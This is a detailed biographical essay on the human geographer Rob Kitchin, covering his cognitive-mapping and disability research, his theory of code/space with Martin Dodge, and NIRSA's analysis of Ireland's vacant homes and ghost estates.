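# Rob Kitchin: The Career of a Geographer of Software, Data and Cities

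## Who is Rob Kitchin, and what did he study before data?

Rob Kitchin is a human geographer at Maynooth University in Ireland. Human geographers study how people and societies use, shape and understand space and place. He is known mainly for his writing about software, big data (data that arrive continuously and in large volume) and smart cities, which run partly on networked sensors, software and real-time data. By 2019, he had written or edited 29 books and given 230 invited talks to audiences from more than 30 disciplines, according to the curriculum vitae in Academia Europaea's *Rob Kitchin*.

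Those subjects came second. For much of the 1990s he studied how people hold the layout of a town in their heads, and then how towns treat disabled people and sexual minorities. In outline, his career runs as follows:

- 1988–1991: BSc in geography, Lancaster
- 1991–1992: MSc in geographic information systems, Leicester
- 1992–1995: PhD in geography, Swansea
- 1995–1996: lecturer at Swansea
- 1996–1998: lecturer at Queen's University Belfast
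- 1998: move to Maynooth
- 2002–2013: director of NIRSA, Maynooth's institute for regional and spatial analysis
- 2005: professor of human geography
- 2011: *Code/Space*, written with his long-term collaborator Martin Dodge
- 2013: first ERC Advanced Grant, a large European Research Council award to an established researcher
- 2014: *The Data Revolution*
- 2022: second ERC Advanced Grant

Kitchin comes from the Wirral, near Liverpool. *An open, connected system that supports researchers across disciplines*, a profile from Ireland's state research funder, Research Ireland, places the start of his academic career in England. That fits his first two degrees, but Academia Europaea lists his first post as Swansea, in Wales.

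At Leicester, Kitchin studied geographic information systems, software that stores data by location so that users can map them and analyse how they relate in space. This training prepared him to treat a student's rough drawing of a town as a set of coordinates in his doctoral work, and he wrote his own program, CMAP, to do it.

### The trouble with measuring a cognitive map

A cognitive map is a person's knowledge of where places are and how they relate to one another. The psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the phrase in 1948 to describe how rats, and by analogy people, find their way. The word "map" has caused confusion ever since, and in *Cognitive maps* (1994) Kitchin distinguished four things that researchers had meant by it. Some meant a literal map, as John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel did when they proposed that the hippocampus, a part of the brain associated with long-term memory, holds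 a three-dimensional model of the world. Others meant that the knowledge resembles a map, or only that people act as if they had one. Kitchin took the fourth and most cautious position, that a cognitive map is a hypothetical construct, a label for processes that researchers infer from behaviour. One reason for caution is that a person may estimate one distance from A to B and a different one from B to A, which no flat map can show.

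His doctoral problem arose because nobody can inspect a cognitive map, so a researcher has to set a task and treat the result as evidence of what the person knows. In the simplest task, the sketch map, people draw the town on a blank sheet. In another, they estimate the distance between every pair of places on a list, and a statistical procedure called multidimensional scaling finds the arrangement of points that best fits their answers. In a third, they estimate the direction of a place they can't see from several locations, and the researcher plots where the lines cross.

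All of these take some skill besides knowing the town. Sketching takes a steady hand, and filling in a table of distances means turning a remembered layout into miles. The test sheet can also help people by showing the coastline as a reference point, which Kitchin called spatial cueing. The researcher may let people choose which places to mark or hand them a list, which he called location cueing. A list forces people to guess. Two tests of the same person can therefore give different results even though the person's knowledge has not changed.

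Kitchin's *Methodological convergence in cognitive mapping research* (1996) compared 13 cognitive mapping tests on 279 first-year geography students who had lived in Swansea for nine or ten weeks. In the main study, 177 of them took four tests each, a week apart. If the tests measured the same thing, a student who came near the top on one should have come near the top on the others. But only seven of 24 comparisons between tests showed a positive relationship, and three of those seven were not significant in another group of students. When five geographers sorted the sketch maps by style, all five agreed on only 17 per cent of them. The table of distances gave poor results for everybody.

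The clearest numbers are in *The effects of spatial and locational cueing* (1998), which he wrote with the geographer Stewart Fotheringham. They took four tests that differed only in the cues. Every student got a sheet showing the geography department and the bus station. Some sheets also showed the coastline, and some students had to place 25 listed locations while others placed whatever they liked. To score the results, the authors used bidimensional regression, which extends the ordinary fitting of a line to pairs of coordinates:

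u = a₁ + b₁x + b₂y + error

v = a₂ − b₂x + b₁y + error

Here (x, y) is where a place really is and (u, v) is where the student put it. The two *a* terms shift the real map, and the two *b* terms rotate and scale it, until it lies as close as possible to the student's version. The r² value measures how well the two maps agree, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect one.

| What the sheet showed | Student chose the places | Researcher listed 25 places |
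|---|---|---|
| Two landmarks | 0.80 (19 students) | 0.55 (19 students) |
| Two landmarks and the coastline | 0.88 (14 students) | 0.52 (33 students) |

The list was the main reason for the low scores. Including the coastline improved the fit when students chose their own places but made no significant difference when they were given a list. When Kitchin and Fotheringham removed the places students had rated as unfamiliar, which had led to guessing, scores on the list tests rose to about the level of the free-choice tests, and the benefit of the coastline reappeared. Running only the 0.55 test would therefore have led a researcher to quite different conclusions than running only the 0.88 test, even with much the same students.

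The higher figure overstates what people know, because people who can choose freely leave out what they don't know. Kitchin's remedy was to use several tests and see where they agree. Researchers must still decide how to average the answers. When the authors averaged everybody's dots for each place before comparing them with the real map, their errors largely cancelled out, and the list no longer had a significant effect on how far the average dot lay from the correct location. Kitchin and Fotheringham had already argued in 1997, also from Swansea data, that the way a researcher pools the answers can change a study's conclusions.

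The groups were small, and each cell of the table holds different students. The group sizes and several test statistics match those of the 1996 paper, so the 1998 paper looks like a second analysis of the same drawings and adds little independent support. Kitchin provided better support by repeating the tests a year later with 102 new students, which gave the same broad pattern. He also conceded that geography students know more about maps than most people, and that Swansea's coast is misleading. Students imagined the bay as straighter than it is and put Mumbles Pier west of the university, when it lies directly south, and this mistake alone was enough to distort whole drawings.

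### Learning a route without sight

In Belfast, Kitchin used these methods outside the classroom. He worked with Reginald Golledge, a geographer at Santa Barbara in California, Mark Blades, a psychologist at Sheffield, and Dan Jacobson, then a doctoral student in Belfast. They asked whether blind people can understand space on the scale of a town. *Understanding spatial concepts at the geographic scale without the use of vision* (Kitchin, Blades and Golledge, 1997) describes three views among researchers. The first is that people blind from birth cannot form spatial concepts. The second is that they can, but that their concepts are inferior to those of sighted people. The third, the difference theory, is that blind people have the same abilities and build up equivalent knowledge by other means, more slowly. Much of the existing evidence came from rooms, buildings and mazes rather than from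 spaces the size of a town.

Jacobson, Kitchin and colleagues (1998), in *Learning A Complex Urban Route Without Sight*, report how ten totally blind, ten partially sighted and ten sighted people learned a 1,600-metre route with 16 choice points through Stranmillis, a Belfast suburb where people from both of the city's communities were happy to walk. A researcher guided each participant round once, without saying "left" or "right". Each participant then led the way three times, while the researchers followed and stepped in if the participant strayed more than five metres. At stops with names like Barking Dog Corner, participants pointed towards other stops that were out of sight. After each walk they led, participants built a model of the route from magnetic pieces on a metal board.

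The researchers scored walkers at every junction from 1 (correct) to 4 (lost). The blind and partially sighted walkers made more mistakes early on. By the third walk on their own, the average scores were 1.01 for the sighted group, 1.00 for the partially sighted and 1.07 for the blind. Their pointing errors averaged 18.5, 18.7 and 22.8 degrees respectively, where guessing would give 90. The groups did not differ significantly in pointing accuracy or in the sequence of turns in their models.

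Jacobson and colleagues took this as support for the difference theory, but the support is weaker than it looks because all ten of the totally blind participants had once been able to see, and the two rival theories are about people blind from birth. The researchers looked to further tests in Santa Barbara to cover that group. With ten people in each group, the study could also have missed a real but modest difference. The evidence is stronger for the practical finding that, after one guided trip and some practice, people with little or no sight could walk a mile of unfamiliar streets almost without error.

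Some participants thought the pointing and model-building had helped them, because these tasks made them work out how the route fitted together. To test this, the team had 38 visually impaired people learn a 483-metre route across the Santa Barbara campus (Blades, Lippa and colleagues, 2002, *The Effect of Spatial Tasks on Visually Impaired Peoples' Wayfinding Abilities*). One group pointed, one described the route aloud, one built models and one just walked. Everybody improved, but the model-builders improved more than those who only walked. So at least one of the tasks used to measure what people had learned in Belfast had probably also helped them learn it.

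### Who is "out of place"?

The Belfast work also included interviews. For *Belfast Without Sight* (1998), Kitchin, Jacobson and colleagues talked to 27 visually impaired people in and around the city about getting lost. Some confusion came from the walker's own mistakes, such as miscounting intersections. Kitchin and colleagues also described "situational" confusion, which came from road works, street furniture and vehicles on the pavement, obstacles that research on cognition could not remove. Both kinds of confusion left people anxious and embarrassed, so they went out alone less.

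Kitchin made the general argument the same year, in an article whose title begins with "Out of place" and "knowing one's place". He argued that people who plan and build towns organise space in ways that keep disabled people apart from everyone else. Disabled people can also tell from these spaces whom they were designed for. A wheelchair user who finds steps at the front door and a ramp round by the bins can see that the architect designed the main entrance for people who can walk. On this view, society creates much of what keeps disabled people out of ordinary life and could remove it.

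The Belfast experiment complicates that argument. At one junction the kerbs were so low that blind people with canes could hardly detect them and walked straight on, yet wheelchair users want low kerbs. Designers can exclude one disabled person while accommodating another, so good intentions are not enough, and somebody has to ask the people concerned.

Kitchin's next papers addressed that problem of asking. His publication list, *Articles/chapters*, includes a 2000 article on disabled people's opinions of disability research, followed in 2001 and 2002 by reflections on participatory action research, in which the people under study help run the project and use its results. One such project produced a map of disabled access, and lobbying with the map won changes to the local environment, which is a different standard of success from a high r².

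Kitchin came to study sexuality partly through his work on disability. In 2000 he and Paul Anderson published a paper on disabled people's access to family planning services. He then published two papers on Belfast with Karen Lysaght. The first, from 2003, is about heterosexism, the treatment of heterosexuality as the only normal way to live, and its place in the geography of everyday life. The second, from 2004, is about sexual citizenship, meaning how far a person's rights and acceptance depend on their sexuality. By then Kitchin had been at Maynooth for several years and had published books about the internet.

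### What carried over

Kitchin skips nearly all of this in his own account of his career, *Rob Kitchin MRIA* (2020), written for the Royal Irish Academy. He begins with the arrival of the internet, names a 1995 piece about it as his first published article, and goes on to software and data. He mentions neither cognitive maps nor disability, though his publication list includes papers on cognitive mapping from 1993 and 1994. Any connection between his early and later work is therefore an inference.

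Kitchin's doctoral work helps explain his later interest in data, up to a point. He showed that a measure of students' knowledge also depended on the sheet of paper they were given. That finding likely encouraged him to ask how other data sets came to look as they do, as he has continued to do. But psychologists had been checking whether different tests of the same thing agree since at least the 1950s, and his solution in the 1990s was technical, with more tests and better filters. He later also asked who collects data and whose interests they serve. Those political questions seem closer to his papers on disability.

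Kitchin may also have kept his habit of doing research with people instead of on them. In 2024 he published a chapter on working with government, "from the inside", to change how it handles data. A government department, however, is much better able to protect its interests than the disabled people he worked with around 2000.

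## How did he and Martin Dodge come to study software?

In his account for the Royal Irish Academy, Kitchin recalls a childhood home with no digital appliances, a first computer in 1991, a first look at the web in 1993 and a modem at home in 1994. The article he calls his first, published in 1995, was about the internet as a resource for geographers, although he had already published papers on cognitive maps. This article is probably "Invisible geography on the Internet", which he wrote with L. Sykes for the *Geographical Magazine*.

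His first book, *Cyberspace* (1998), covered how the internet was changing culture, politics, administration and the economy. He must have been working on it at about the time he and his colleagues were leading blind volunteers round Belfast, so his early and later interests overlapped more than his own account suggests.

### Mapping the internet

Martin Dodge, also a geographer, worked in the early 2000s at the Centre for Advanced Spatial Analysis, a research centre at University College London, and had moved to the geography department at Manchester by 2009. He had been collecting maps of the internet on a website since the late 1990s, and Kitchin had written a book about the internet's effects on society. These projects suggest what each brought to the partnership. The order of their names is less helpful, since Dodge comes first on the early books and Kitchin on *Code/Space*.

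Dodge and Kitchin wrote two books. *Mapping Cyberspace* (2000) examined where the internet was, how it affected places, and what sort of spaces people encountered online. *Atlas of Cyberspace* (2001) collected over 300 colour images from 30 years of mapping. It covered the cables and their traffic, the web, online conversation, and cyberspace as artists, novelists and film-makers had imagined it. They have let people download the whole book free since 2008.

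A map of cables is a map in the usual sense because it shows where the cables are. A conversation on a message board has no location, so whoever maps it has to decide what "near" and "far" should mean. The *Atlas* treated both kinds of map equally and examined why people were making them at all.

In a 2001 article, "Placing cyberspace: why geography still matters", Dodge and Kitchin disagreed with some writers in the 1990s who expected the internet to make location unimportant. Their *Flying through code/space* (2004) made a related point about air travel. Fast connections cluster in certain places, and those places keep attracting people and money.

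### From the internet to the check-in desk

In the early 2000s, Kitchin and Dodge turned from studying the internet to studying the software inside airports, supermarkets, offices and homes. In *From a single line of code to an entire city*, Kitchin (2016) later described his books as a loose trilogy: *Mapping Cyberspace* on infrastructure, *Code/Space* on software and *The Data Revolution* on data.

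The change of subject was a big one, because software affects people even when they aren't using a computer. In the 1990s people went online for a while and then came off, but the software in a supermarket till affects everyone in the queue, including people who have never owned a computer. The geographers Nigel Thrift and Shaun French had already written in 2002 about code becoming part of the background of everyday life, and Dodge and Kitchin quoted them when setting out their own definitions.

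Many people were studying how digital technology affected cities, but Kitchin and Dodge thought this work was incomplete. As the internet researcher Heather Ford notes in her *Review of ‘code/space’* (2014), they compared it to studying the effects of ill health on society without looking at particular diseases and their causes. A new field called software studies did look at causes, by examining how code works, but most of its scholars treated space as a neutral backdrop, which geographers had reason to question.

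By 2009 enough researchers were studying the subject to fill a themed issue of the journal *Environment and Planning A*. Dodge, Kitchin and Zook wrote the introduction, *How does software make space?*

### The theory of *Code/Space*

*Code/Space: Software and Everyday Life* appeared in 2011, with chapters on air travel, the home and consumption. Kitchin and Dodge began by sorting the places where software turns up. In terms of an airport, their categories are roughly these:

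- Coded objects carry code or need it to work, like a luggage tag with a barcode.
- Coded infrastructures are networks that link such objects, or that software monitors and controls, like the network behind air traffic control.
- Coded processes are the transactions that run across those networks, like checking a passport number against a database.
- Coded assemblages are what results when several of these systems come to depend on one another, like the airport as a whole.

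Wilson (2012), reviewing the book, lists more of its coinages: "codejects", which are objects that depend on their code; "logjects", which are codejects with a network connection or some awareness; and "capta", the data that a system selects and keeps about a person's life. Another reviewer, Taylor Shelton, thought the new terms confused the argument more than they clarified it, which seems true of "logject" at least.

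Kitchin and Dodge's distinction between coded space and code/space has lasted. In a coded space, software helps, but the space still works without it. For example, if the surveillance cameras and traffic control systems on a city street fail, traffic may be slower and less safe, but people can still use the street. In a code/space, the software is essential. Kitchin's example is a supermarket whose checkout software crashes. Staff can no longer take payment by hand, so the building functions as a warehouse instead of a shop.

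Dodge and Kitchin distinguished code/spaces from coded spaces by whether people could carry on without the computers, not by the number of lines of code. A room can be full of computers and still be only a coded space.

This rests on a more abstract claim about space. In *Code and the Transduction of Space* (2005), Dodge and Kitchin argued that space is always being made, although people usually think of it as a container that exists before anything happens in it. A hall with desks and rope barriers is a check-in area only because people keep checking in there, and each new passenger remakes it. They called this remaking "transduction", a term from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon. They used "technicity" for the power of a technology to make things happen, and drew their examples from the lives of three Londoners.

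Software takes part in transduction because it repeatedly helps to determine what people can do in a place. It doesn't create the floors and walls. When the system crashes, the walls stay up, but people can no longer do what they came to do. In a 2015 review for Forum Vies Mobiles, a research institute on mobility, Javier Caletrío describes software as influencing the range of possibilities.

Kitchin and Dodge paired transduction with "automated management", which they define on their project page as software gathering information about people and things and making judgements about them without human scrutiny. They added that software also empowers people and improves many lives, but Shelton still found the book too negative about software.

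They had meanwhile applied the same idea to maps. In "Rethinking maps" (2007), they argued that a map is never finished, because ink on paper becomes a map each time someone reads it as one, to find a street for example, and does so a little differently for each reader.

### A flight, step by step

Dodge and Kitchin's first and most fully developed example was air travel. In the 2004 paper, they followed a passenger from buying the ticket to flying.

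The passenger books through a website, which relies on a booking database and on encryption for the card payment. The airline also runs software that estimates how many people won't turn up, so that it can sell more seats than the plane has. When too many do turn up, the airline leaves somebody behind, and staff tend to blame the computer. Dodge and Kitchin pointed out that the computer has made no error, since the airline bought the software to keep its planes full. If the booking system goes down, the website can still display information but can't sell tickets.

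At check-in, an agent uses the codes on the ticket to confirm that it matches the passenger and that the passenger may go on to the next stage. Most of the codes mean nothing to the passenger, and an electronic ticket reduces them to a single number. According to Dodge and Kitchin, agents had neither the training nor the authority to check people in by hand, and the destination airport would not have accepted passengers who arrived that way. So when the system fails, passengers have to wait in the check-in hall.

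Security checks began before the passenger reached the airport. An American system called CAPPS (computer assisted passenger prescreening system) searched routine details, such as how someone had paid for a ticket, for signs of suspicious activity. A passenger it flagged could face extra searches and questions. Security can also fail while the software is working, because nobody can pass through if guards close the area after an alert. Dodge and Kitchin insisted that the software and the physical place in a code/space depend on each other, so the space stops working if either is lost.

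Boarding depends on all the earlier checks, on the screens that send people to the right gate, and on a plane that can leave. The Boeing 747-400 needed about 400,000 lines of code for its cockpit systems, and the newer 777 needed more than four million. Air traffic control must also be working, and when it fails, people can end up sleeping on the departure lounge floor. When the Tokyo control centre crashed on 1 and 2 March 2003, airlines cancelled more than 200 flights.

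The Tokyo crash is good evidence that flying depends on software. The evidence that check-in does is weaker, because Dodge and Kitchin stated that there was no manual alternative but did not examine an actual breakdown. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and some passengers in India flew with handwritten boarding passes. Check-in was slow and chaotic, but it still worked. Whether a place is a code/space therefore depends partly on management. An airline that keeps paper forms, and staff who know how to use them, can turn a code/space back into a coded space.

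### Does the software decide everything?

Dodge and Kitchin admitted that their idea "smacks of technological determinism", the view that technology determines how people live, but they rejected the charge.

Their best argument was that staff use their own judgement. An official may let through a passenger whose papers are incomplete or who has set off an alarm, and another official on another day may refuse. Passengers also spend most of their time in an airport shopping, eating and staring into space, with the software in the background. Crew and passengers experience the same plane differently, and class, gender and race affect how people treat one another there. Some people also evade the controls by smuggling goods or crossing a border illegally.

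All of this shows that software doesn't control everything people do in an airport. The claim that there are no alternatives when the software fails can still be true, because an agent who can overrule a working system about one passenger may be helpless when the system is down and 300 people are in the queue.

In 2004 Kitchin and Dodge accepted the American lawyer Lawrence Lessig's claim that "code is law", and described airports as places where this was true. They changed their minds in *Airport code/spaces* (Kitchin and Dodge, 2009), where they argued that code is not law by itself, because what it does depends on the people who work with it. This is the better position, and it follows from what they had already said about staff.

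To explain why passengers put up with airport software, Dodge and Kitchin drew on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who studied how ways of talking make an arrangement seem like common sense. They identified five justifications for the software: security, safety, savings, convenience and the romance of "free skies". These can conflict, as savings and security did when much of the blame for the attacks of 11 September 2001 fell on cost-cutting in passenger screening.

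### Prizes and objections

The book won the Association of American Geographers' Meridian Book Award for outstanding scholarly work in geography in 2011, and the library magazine *CHOICE* named it an outstanding academic title the same year.

Reviews were more mixed. Dodge (2012), in *Book Reviews*, a post on his blog, quoted Gwilym Eades's review in the journal *Cartographica*. Eades called the survey of software in everyday life rigorous, but thought it rested on "a flawed theoretical framework". His main doubts were about the limits of software studies as a field, which he thought the book had inherited.

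Wilson's more practical complaint was that Kitchin and Dodge did not suggest that critics of software write any themselves. The pair did recommend that researchers observe programmers at work and trace how a piece of code has changed over time, and they proposed an ethics of forgetting, under which systems that record people's lives would deliberately lose some of the data. Wilson found the omission surprising, since scholars in neighbouring fields were already writing software, and he asked how people might "code differently". It is odder still because Kitchin had written his own mapping program for his doctorate.

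In 2013 the journal *Dialogues in Human Geography* published a round-table on the book. Maynooth University's *Code/Space book reviews* (2013) names the four reviewers as Paul Adams, Aharon Kellerman, Sam Kinsley and Mark Wilson (a different Wilson). Dodge and Kitchin replied in a short article on the nature, production and "enrolment" of software.

Other geographers still use the idea. In the encyclopedia entry *Code/Space*, Cheshire (2020) granted that some of the early examples now looked low-tech, but argued that the spread of code had made the theory more relevant. That spread has also made the distinction between coded space and code/space less useful, because code/space now describes so much of the city that the term distinguishes little. In 2004 Dodge and Kitchin thought that most everyday places were coded spaces and that airports were unusual. By 2016 Kitchin was writing that much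 of the city was code/space.

### What Kitchin changed in 2016

In his 2016 chapter, Kitchin called the book provisional and wrote that it "very much fetishised software", meaning that it overstated code's role in what happens in cities. He still wanted people to read code closely, and he praised a book by Nick Montfort and colleagues about a single line of code. But he now thought that reading code on its own separated it from everything that made it work.

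His correction began with what engineers call a stack, the layers that make up a digital system. He listed six: the hardware, the operating system, the data, the code, the interface and the users. Each affects the others. For instance, the hardware limits the choice of operating system, and the form of the data influences how programmers write the algorithms.

He drew on his newer work on data to surround the stack with the money, laws, institutions and ideas that shape it. His example was a geographic information system, the kind of software he had studied at Leicester. The system can't exist without code, but someone who read only the code would miss the data standards, the legal rules, the arguments about running costs and the many people who keep the system up to date.

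A city contains millions of such systems, some working together and some in competition. Kitchin thought that scholars of technology studied one system at a time and lost sight of the city, and that urban scholars rarely examined how the systems worked. He wanted each group to take up more of the other's subject until their work overlapped.

This is a fairer picture of how software works, but it is harder to use. Anyone could apply the original theory's test, which was to take away the software and see what people could still do. The new framework is closer to a list of everything that might matter, and it gives researchers little help deciding what matters most in a particular case. Kitchin kept the test, and the 2016 chapter includes both the supermarket and the airport, but most of the additions have no comparable test.

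He conceded that applying the framework would be arduous for one person and suggested that a team could do it. By then he had a team working on The Programmable City, a five-year project with European Research Council funding and ten subprojects.

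## What did he run at Maynooth, and how has he been honoured?

Kitchin became director of the National Institute for Regional and Spatial Analysis (NIRSA) in 2002, four years after he moved to Maynooth and over a decade before he led The Programmable City. He held the post until 2013, through the height of Ireland's property boom and the crash that followed.

### NIRSA and its offshoots

Maynooth set up NIRSA in January 2001 to study how social and economic development differs across Ireland and to train graduate students. Maynooth University's *National Institute for Regional and Spatial Analysis (NIRSA)* lists three partners: Mary Immaculate College in Limerick, the Institute of Technology in Sligo and Queen's University Belfast. ICLRD's *NUI Nirsa* adds colleges in Galway and Waterford and leaves out Belfast, so the membership probably changed. Much of NIRSA's work was practical, including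 research commissioned by public bodies and charities, and its subjects ranged from urban regeneration to health care and waste management.

As director, Kitchin also won grants for facilities that several universities could share. Academia Europaea lists his main projects:

- Irish Social Sciences Platform (2007–2013), a national research platform with €16.5m and eight institutions, which he chaired
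- Digital Repository of Ireland (2009–2017), a national archive for digital material, with €5.2m and six institutions
- All-Island Research Observatory, or AIRO (2005–2017), which makes maps and data sets covering both parts of Ireland
- International Centre for Local and Regional Development, or ICLRD (2002–2013), with €1.8m and four institutions
- Irish Qualitative Data Archive (2007–2013), which keeps social science material such as interviews

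AIRO's job was awkward because Ireland and Northern Ireland run separate censuses, so anyone mapping the whole island must first make the two sets of figures match. In 2007, Kitchin, Fotheringham and others published an article on how to make data from either side of the border more compatible.

By June 2019, Kitchin had co-written or led 47 awards worth about €36m, a large sum for a geographer. He did not control all of it, because the Irish Social Sciences Platform and the Digital Repository, which probably account for three-fifths of the total, shared their funds among many institutions.

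In 2015 the university created the Maynooth University Social Sciences Institute (MUSSI), which took in NIRSA. Maynooth University announced in September 2021 that Kitchin had taken over at MUSSI to stand in for its director, Linda Connolly, during her one-year sabbatical. Sun and Feng (2024), in *Digital lives and data-driven smart urbanism of Rob Kitchin*, accurately call him a "former director" of the institute.

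### How many homes were empty?

NIRSA's best-known public work was about empty houses. *A Haunted Landscape* (Kitchin, Gleeson and colleagues, 2010) reports that builders completed 553,267 homes in Ireland between January 1996 and December 2005, while the number of households grew by only about 346,400. By 2007 the average second-hand house cost almost 12 times the average industrial wage, up from about four times in 1995. When prices collapsed, developers could not repay the banks, and the government created the National Asset Management Agency (NAMA) to buy the loans.

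On 23 November 2009, geographers met to discuss what NAMA would mean for different parts of the country. The next day, Kitchin described the meeting on his own blog, The View from the Blue House, in a post titled *Ireland after NAMA* (2009). He thought journalists focused too much on powerful individuals and economists wrote as if every part of the country faced the same risks. The group decided to publish its analysis on a shared blog, Ireland After NAMA. By 2 December the blog was running, and Ó Riain (2009) had recommended its map of empty homes in a notice also called *Ireland after NAMA*.

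TheStory.ie's *Ghost estates in Ireland* discussed an early analysis by Kitchin and two colleagues, which found 74 housing estates where more than 30 per cent of homes had been empty or under construction for over two years. Then, in January 2010, NIRSA estimated that 302,625 homes were vacant nationwide, which RTÉ's *300,000 empty homes, research finds* called more than double the official estimate. According to The Irish Times' *621 'ghost estates' built across State*, the housing minister, Michael Finneran, had told the cabinet that 100,000 to 140,000 homes were empty, and the construction industry claimed 40,000. O'Connor (2010), in *Counting Vacant Houses (And Their Cost)*, thought it "madness" that people could disagree so widely about a basic fact, and argued that poor information had helped cause the crash.

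The disagreement was partly about what to count:

| Source | Number of homes | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Construction industry | about 40,000 | New homes that nobody had bought |
| Housing minister | 100,000–140,000 | Described as empty homes |
| NIRSA, January 2010 | 302,625 | Vacant homes, including some holiday homes |
| NIRSA, July 2010 | 252,029 | Vacant homes, without holiday homes |
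| Census, 2011 | 230,056 | Vacant homes, without holiday homes |

The minister's figure looks like an estimate of surplus homes, meaning empty homes beyond the normal number that are vacant because people move, die or are trying to sell. In 2009 the consultants DKM and the environment department had estimated that 228,000 to 253,000 homes were vacant and that 122,000 to 147,000 of these were surplus, which is close to the minister's range. If the minister was quoting a surplus, the headline "more than double" compared two different things.

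NIRSA's first figure was also too high. RTÉ reported that it left out holiday homes, but Kitchin and colleagues explained in July that it included some holiday homes that the 2006 census had missed. The 2011 census, which Kitchin (2019) discusses in *Ghost Estates*, found about 72,000 fewer vacant homes than NIRSA first announced. The revised figure was about 22,000 too high, though people may have moved into some homes in the 16 months between the estimate and the census. NIRSA was still much closer to the truth about vacancy than the minister or the builders.

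### Calculating the surplus

In July 2010, Kitchin and colleagues published their own estimate of the surplus at the end of 2009, with all the steps. They began with the 216,533 homes that the 2006 census had recorded as vacant, then took off 6 per cent of the housing stock as normal vacancy and 23,000 for uncounted holiday homes. That left 87,356. They added the homes that builders had completed since the census and subtracted those that had probably become too old to live in, at a rate of six per thousand each year:

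Available homes = 87,356 + 217,101 − 44,425 = 260,032

For demand, they assumed that households had kept growing as fast as they did between 1996 and 2006, and added an allowance for new holiday homes:

Homes needed = 126,782 + 13,002 = 139,784

Surplus = 260,032 − 139,784 = 120,248

Most of these assumptions were cautious. The normal vacancy rate was 3.4 per cent in Britain and 3.2 per cent in the Netherlands, so allowing 6 per cent lowered the estimate of the Irish surplus. The model also lowered it by assuming that the number of households was still growing at boom rates, when people had begun to leave the country. Kitchin later calculated a surplus of about 110,000 from the 2011 census, which suggests that the model worked well.

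A team at University College Dublin put the surplus higher, at more than 170,000, in *Managing an Unstable Housing Market* (2010). The two teams used much of the same census and building data, so the difference came mostly from their assumptions.

NIRSA's model was also the only one to cover every county. If the number of households kept growing at the old rate, the surplus would last about five weeks in Fingal, just north of Dublin, and more than 12 years in Leitrim, a rural county in the north-west. Kitchin had told the Irish Times in January that Leitrim needed about 588 new houses between 2006 and 2009 and got 2,945. The estimated need rose to 1,035 in the July model, which included holiday homes, but builders had still put up nearly three times as many.

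### The ghost estates

The economist David McWilliams coined the term "ghost estate" in 2006. To count them, NIRSA defined a ghost estate as a development of ten or more houses in which at least half were empty or under construction. The researchers searched a national address database for estates built after 2005, checked the results against property websites, and visited 60 of the estates. They found 620 ghost estates, containing 19,262 homes, and warned that the database probably missed some.

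In May 2010 government surveyors found 2,846 "unfinished" estates. The official definition was broader than NIRSA's, covering any estate of two or more homes with incomplete building work or services, and recently finished estates where as few as 10 per cent of homes were empty, so this figure did not correct NIRSA's count. Kitchin, O'Callaghan and Gleeson (2014), in *The New Ruins of Ireland*, applied NIRSA's stricter definition to the 2011 survey and counted 777 ghost estates. Building had largely stopped by then, so the increase over NIRSA's 2010 count supports their suspicion that they had missed some estates that year.

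Kitchin and colleagues blamed the planning system as well as the banks. They argued that developers could not have built the estates without planning permission, however much the banks lent. The counties with the most empty homes in 2006 later built the most new ones in proportion to their housing stock. Five of these counties had benefited from a tax scheme meant to bring people to the upper Shannon. Builders completed 30,695 houses there between 1996 and 2006, while the number of households rose by 18,896. The researchers called for an independent review of planning, like the official reports on the banks.

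This was good evidence that planners had failed to restrain the boom, but weaker evidence of why, because figures for houses and households can't show whether a council gave in to a developer, wanted the fees or misjudged demand.

Kitchin later admitted that "ghost" was also a slightly misleading word, because people lived on nearly all the estates. In 2013 almost half of the dwellings in the government's survey had unfinished roads, and about a fifth had no drinking water. The government set aside €5m for urgent safety work and left the rest to voluntary agreements between residents, councils, developers and banks. Kitchin thought this approach was slow and cheap.

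The 2014 article was harsher about NAMA, accusing it of protecting developers and banks at the public's expense, and reported a common belief that the agency would lose money. NAMA ended with a surplus of several billion euros. The surplus does not settle whether the criticism was fair, because NAMA had bought the loans at less than half their face value and taxpayers had already covered much of the banks' losses.

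By 2017 only 276 unfinished estates remained, most of them in rural counties, while the main cities were short of housing. Kitchin had expected this mismatch, telling RTÉ in January 2010 that many of the empty homes were in the wrong places.

### Journals and the dominance of English

Kitchin edited the journal *Social and Cultural Geography* for 11 years, according to Social Science Space. He was probably an editor from the start, since the journal began publishing in 2000 and he later analysed its submissions from 1999 onwards. By about 2014 he was also an editor of *Progress in Human Geography* and *Dialogues in Human Geography*, which began in 2011 and prints articles alongside responses from other scholars. In 2025 he and four colleagues wrote the opening editorial of a sister journal, *Dialogues on Digital Society*.

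An editor has some power over whose work other people read. In 2005 Kitchin published an article in *Social and Cultural Geography* on "disrupting and destabilising" what he called Anglo-American and English-language hegemony in geography, meaning dominance that people come to accept as normal. When British and American universities dominate a subject, scholars everywhere take up their debates. Because English also dominates, scholars elsewhere have to write in a second language to reach an international audience, which rarely reads what they publish at home.

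Kitchin had already started to act on this. In 2003 he introduced "country reports", surveys of social and cultural geography in particular countries, and in 2007 he edited *Mapping Worlds*, a book with an international view of the subject. These gave more space to geographers outside Britain and America but did less about language, since everything was still published in English.

He had the same aim for the 12-volume *International Encyclopedia of Human Geography* (2009), which he edited with Nigel Thrift. Its editors and authors came from several countries, and Kitchin hoped it would weaken Anglo-American control over reference works. But its publisher was Elsevier, and some authors withdrew two years before publication.

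### The quarrel over Elsevier

Elsevier's parent group, Reed Elsevier, also owned Reed Exhibitions, which ran one of the world's largest arms fairs in London every two years. In early 2007 the geographers Paul Chatterton and Dave Featherstone called for a boycott in *Political Geography*, an Elsevier journal. They argued that academics who wrote, reviewed or edited for Elsevier were adding to the profits of a company involved in the arms trade, and that running arms fairs was incompatible with publishing scholarship.

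Keith Halfacree of Swansea, who had written with Kitchin in the 1990s about popular music, was among those who joined the boycott. In *An open letter to Elsevier and all those involved in the IEHG*, Halfacree (2007) suspended work on his three entries for the encyclopedia and urged its editors to reconsider their own involvement. He found the decision difficult because he disliked breaking commitments, and he limited his boycott to the encyclopedia.

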